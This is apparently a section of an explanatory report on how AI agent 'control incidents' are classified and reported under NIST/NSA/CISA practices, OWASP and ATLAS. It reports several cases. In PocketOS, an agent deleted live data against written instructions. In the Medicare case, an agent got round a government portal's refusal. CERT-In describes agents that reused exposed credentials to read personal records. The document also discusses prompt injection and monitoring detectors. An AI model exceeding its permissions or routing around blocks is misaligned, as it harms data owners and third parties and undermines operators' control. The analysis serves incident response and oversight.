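The Drift incident fits poorly into the schemes for classifying agent risks and incidents because Drift's AI played no part in the theft. OWASP's headings cover it only if they count an agent's credentials as part of the agent even when the agent is idle. The ordinary term "cybersecurity incident" was enough for the customers who lost data.

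PocketOS is the clearest control incident of the three. The agent's task was to fix a test environment, and it deleted live data against written instructions. The incident probably also meets the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers violations of security policy. The part of the definition about acting "without lawful authority" fits less well, because the token was valid.

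Whether the Medicare case counts as a control incident depends on whose rule the agent broke. A control incident requires a breach of measures that the operator imposed. The operator was OpenAI, but the refusal came from Services Australia. The case qualifies if OpenAI had told the agent to respect access restrictions, or if everyone would take that rule for granted. The agencies probably meant to include such cases, since they list compromising a third party's system among the things an agent could do during a control incident. A developer that wanted a low incident count could still argue that its agent had broken none of the developer's own rules.

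Services Australia couldn't have settled this, because it saw only requests to its portal. Even OpenAI might not find the answer obvious, because an instruction to complete a task can look like permission to get round obstacles. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* warns that an agent shouldn't treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route.

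### When nobody knows the cause

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a training exercise by the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, shows how the same evidence can support different labels. The fictional company Ferncliff Bookings has 35 employees and an agent, Harbor, that answers support tickets and makes small changes to bookings. One morning, Harbor's account starts reading and editing the records of 19 customers whom the ticket never mentioned. The account uses a credential that the company should have replaced every 90 days, but nobody had added it to the replacement list. The team has to act before it knows whether the agent is faulty, someone stole the credential, or a customer hid an instruction in a ticket.

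| Cause | Control incident? | Closest OWASP entry | Closest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its task unprompted | Yes, if significant | Rogue Agents | None |
| An outsider used its key | No | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Valid Accounts |
| A customer planted an instruction | No | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection |

In all three cases the booking system's log could show the same account making the same changes, and the company would first revoke the credential. Ferncliff could later look for a planted instruction in the tickets or for requests from an unfamiliar address, but its 19 customers could not check for either.

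The BeyondTrust expert whom Lebanon24 summarises argues that the October definition's exclusion of prompt injection is hard to apply, because the agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens, while investigators do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so this conclusion suits its business, but the exercise supports it. A report form could ask first what the agent's account did and what it affected, then record the cause separately, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Otherwise a company under pressure will guess, and may prefer a guess that blames an outsider.

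Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) bases its incident categories on how well an organisation can observe and contain a system, rather than on the cause of the incident. It considers existing frameworks, including NIST's, inadequate for AI whose reasons nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. The institute worries that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread will shut everything down. For a water utility, suspending every agent at once could be more disruptive than the original fault.

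### Laboratories and victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the October practices address the laboratories but not the organisations their agents break into, and that the list of things to monitor omits identity. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident detection and response to potential victims and would benefit from more attention to them.

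His description of the audience is accurate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is particularly for agents that are not yet deployed and have "reduced safeguards". Few utilities will ever run such agents. One of the ten practices covers coordinating with affected parties, and NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the document has no advice for the victim's own staff. If OpenAI had followed it, the company would have contacted Services Australia, whose staff would still have had no guidance from it on how to recognise an agent in their logs.

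The complaint is correct that the list omits identity, since it names only the model, harness, host and network. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports the same four. But the document does address identity elsewhere. Its practices call for least privilege and credential management during preparation and for revoking credentials after an incident, and they cite NIST's report on protecting identity tokens. In its article, BeyondTrust, another security company, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the complaint and considers identity the strongest part of the 14-page guidance, although the document seldom uses the word.

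The omission matters more to victims than to laboratories. A utility can't monitor someone else's model, harness or host, but it can see which accounts log in to its own systems and what they do. Recent cases in India support Parnes here. CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, reported that agents under evaluation had used exposed credentials to reach live systems at Indian organisations and had read business records that included personal data. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that the agents reused the credentials in separate operations and that none of the organisations seems to have noticed. Better account monitoring might have caught that, but it would not have caught the Medicare breach, where the agent used no account.

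### Sharing reports

Under the October practices, a developer first meets any legal duty to report, then voluntarily sends details of control incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and any system it compromised. This would help researchers compare incidents, but they would be relying on the developer's explanation of its own agent. It is unclear how much of this information will reach infrastructure operators.

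India also relies on companies to disclose incidents. CERT-In learned of each case from an AI provider that had reviewed its own records. The advisory doesn't name the providers, models or victims, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the cases also appears in a company's published account. Adding CERT-In's cases to a list of company disclosures could therefore count some of them twice.

Even a well-known incident can be recorded as two. IT Brew dates the PocketOS deletion to May 2026, but it happened on 24 April, so someone compiling a database from news reports could enter it under both months. A shared incident number, like those used for software vulnerabilities since 1999, would prevent this more reliably than a better definition.

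NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute may divide its main incident-response guide in two. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. The overloaded transformer, which has no obvious category now, would belong in the second part.

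### Whether anyone uses the terms consistently

There is very little evidence that organisations apply any of these schemes in the same way. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, which suggests that they had neither. The National Law Review expects the October definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would spread the terms, but an insurer and its customer would have opposing interests in whether an event counted as "uninstructed".

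The closest thing to a test comes from Snowflake. *Beyond the Prompt* describes the company's detector, which looks for dangerous activity in records of what agents did. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged and found that 561, or 92 per cent, were authorised work. They confirmed 21 detections, listed two more as candidates and set aside 26 because they needed more context. The reviewers had the original requests and evidence of who had authorised what, yet they left more cases open than they confirmed. A victim with only its own server logs would presumably do worse. Snowflake reported these results itself, and it built the detector to find misuse by people rather than misbehaving agents.

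A proper test would give the same reports to several analysts and compare their answers. High agreement can be misleading when most reports are not control incidents. Suppose two analysts read 100 reports, each labels ten of them control incidents, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had picked their ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82 anyway. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

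(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each analyst called ten reports control incidents. At least one analyst gave 15 reports that label, but both gave it to only five of them. A regulator given the count of ten from either analyst would not know that they disagreed. NIST is considering group exercises on agent incidents and could run this test at one of them at little extra cost.
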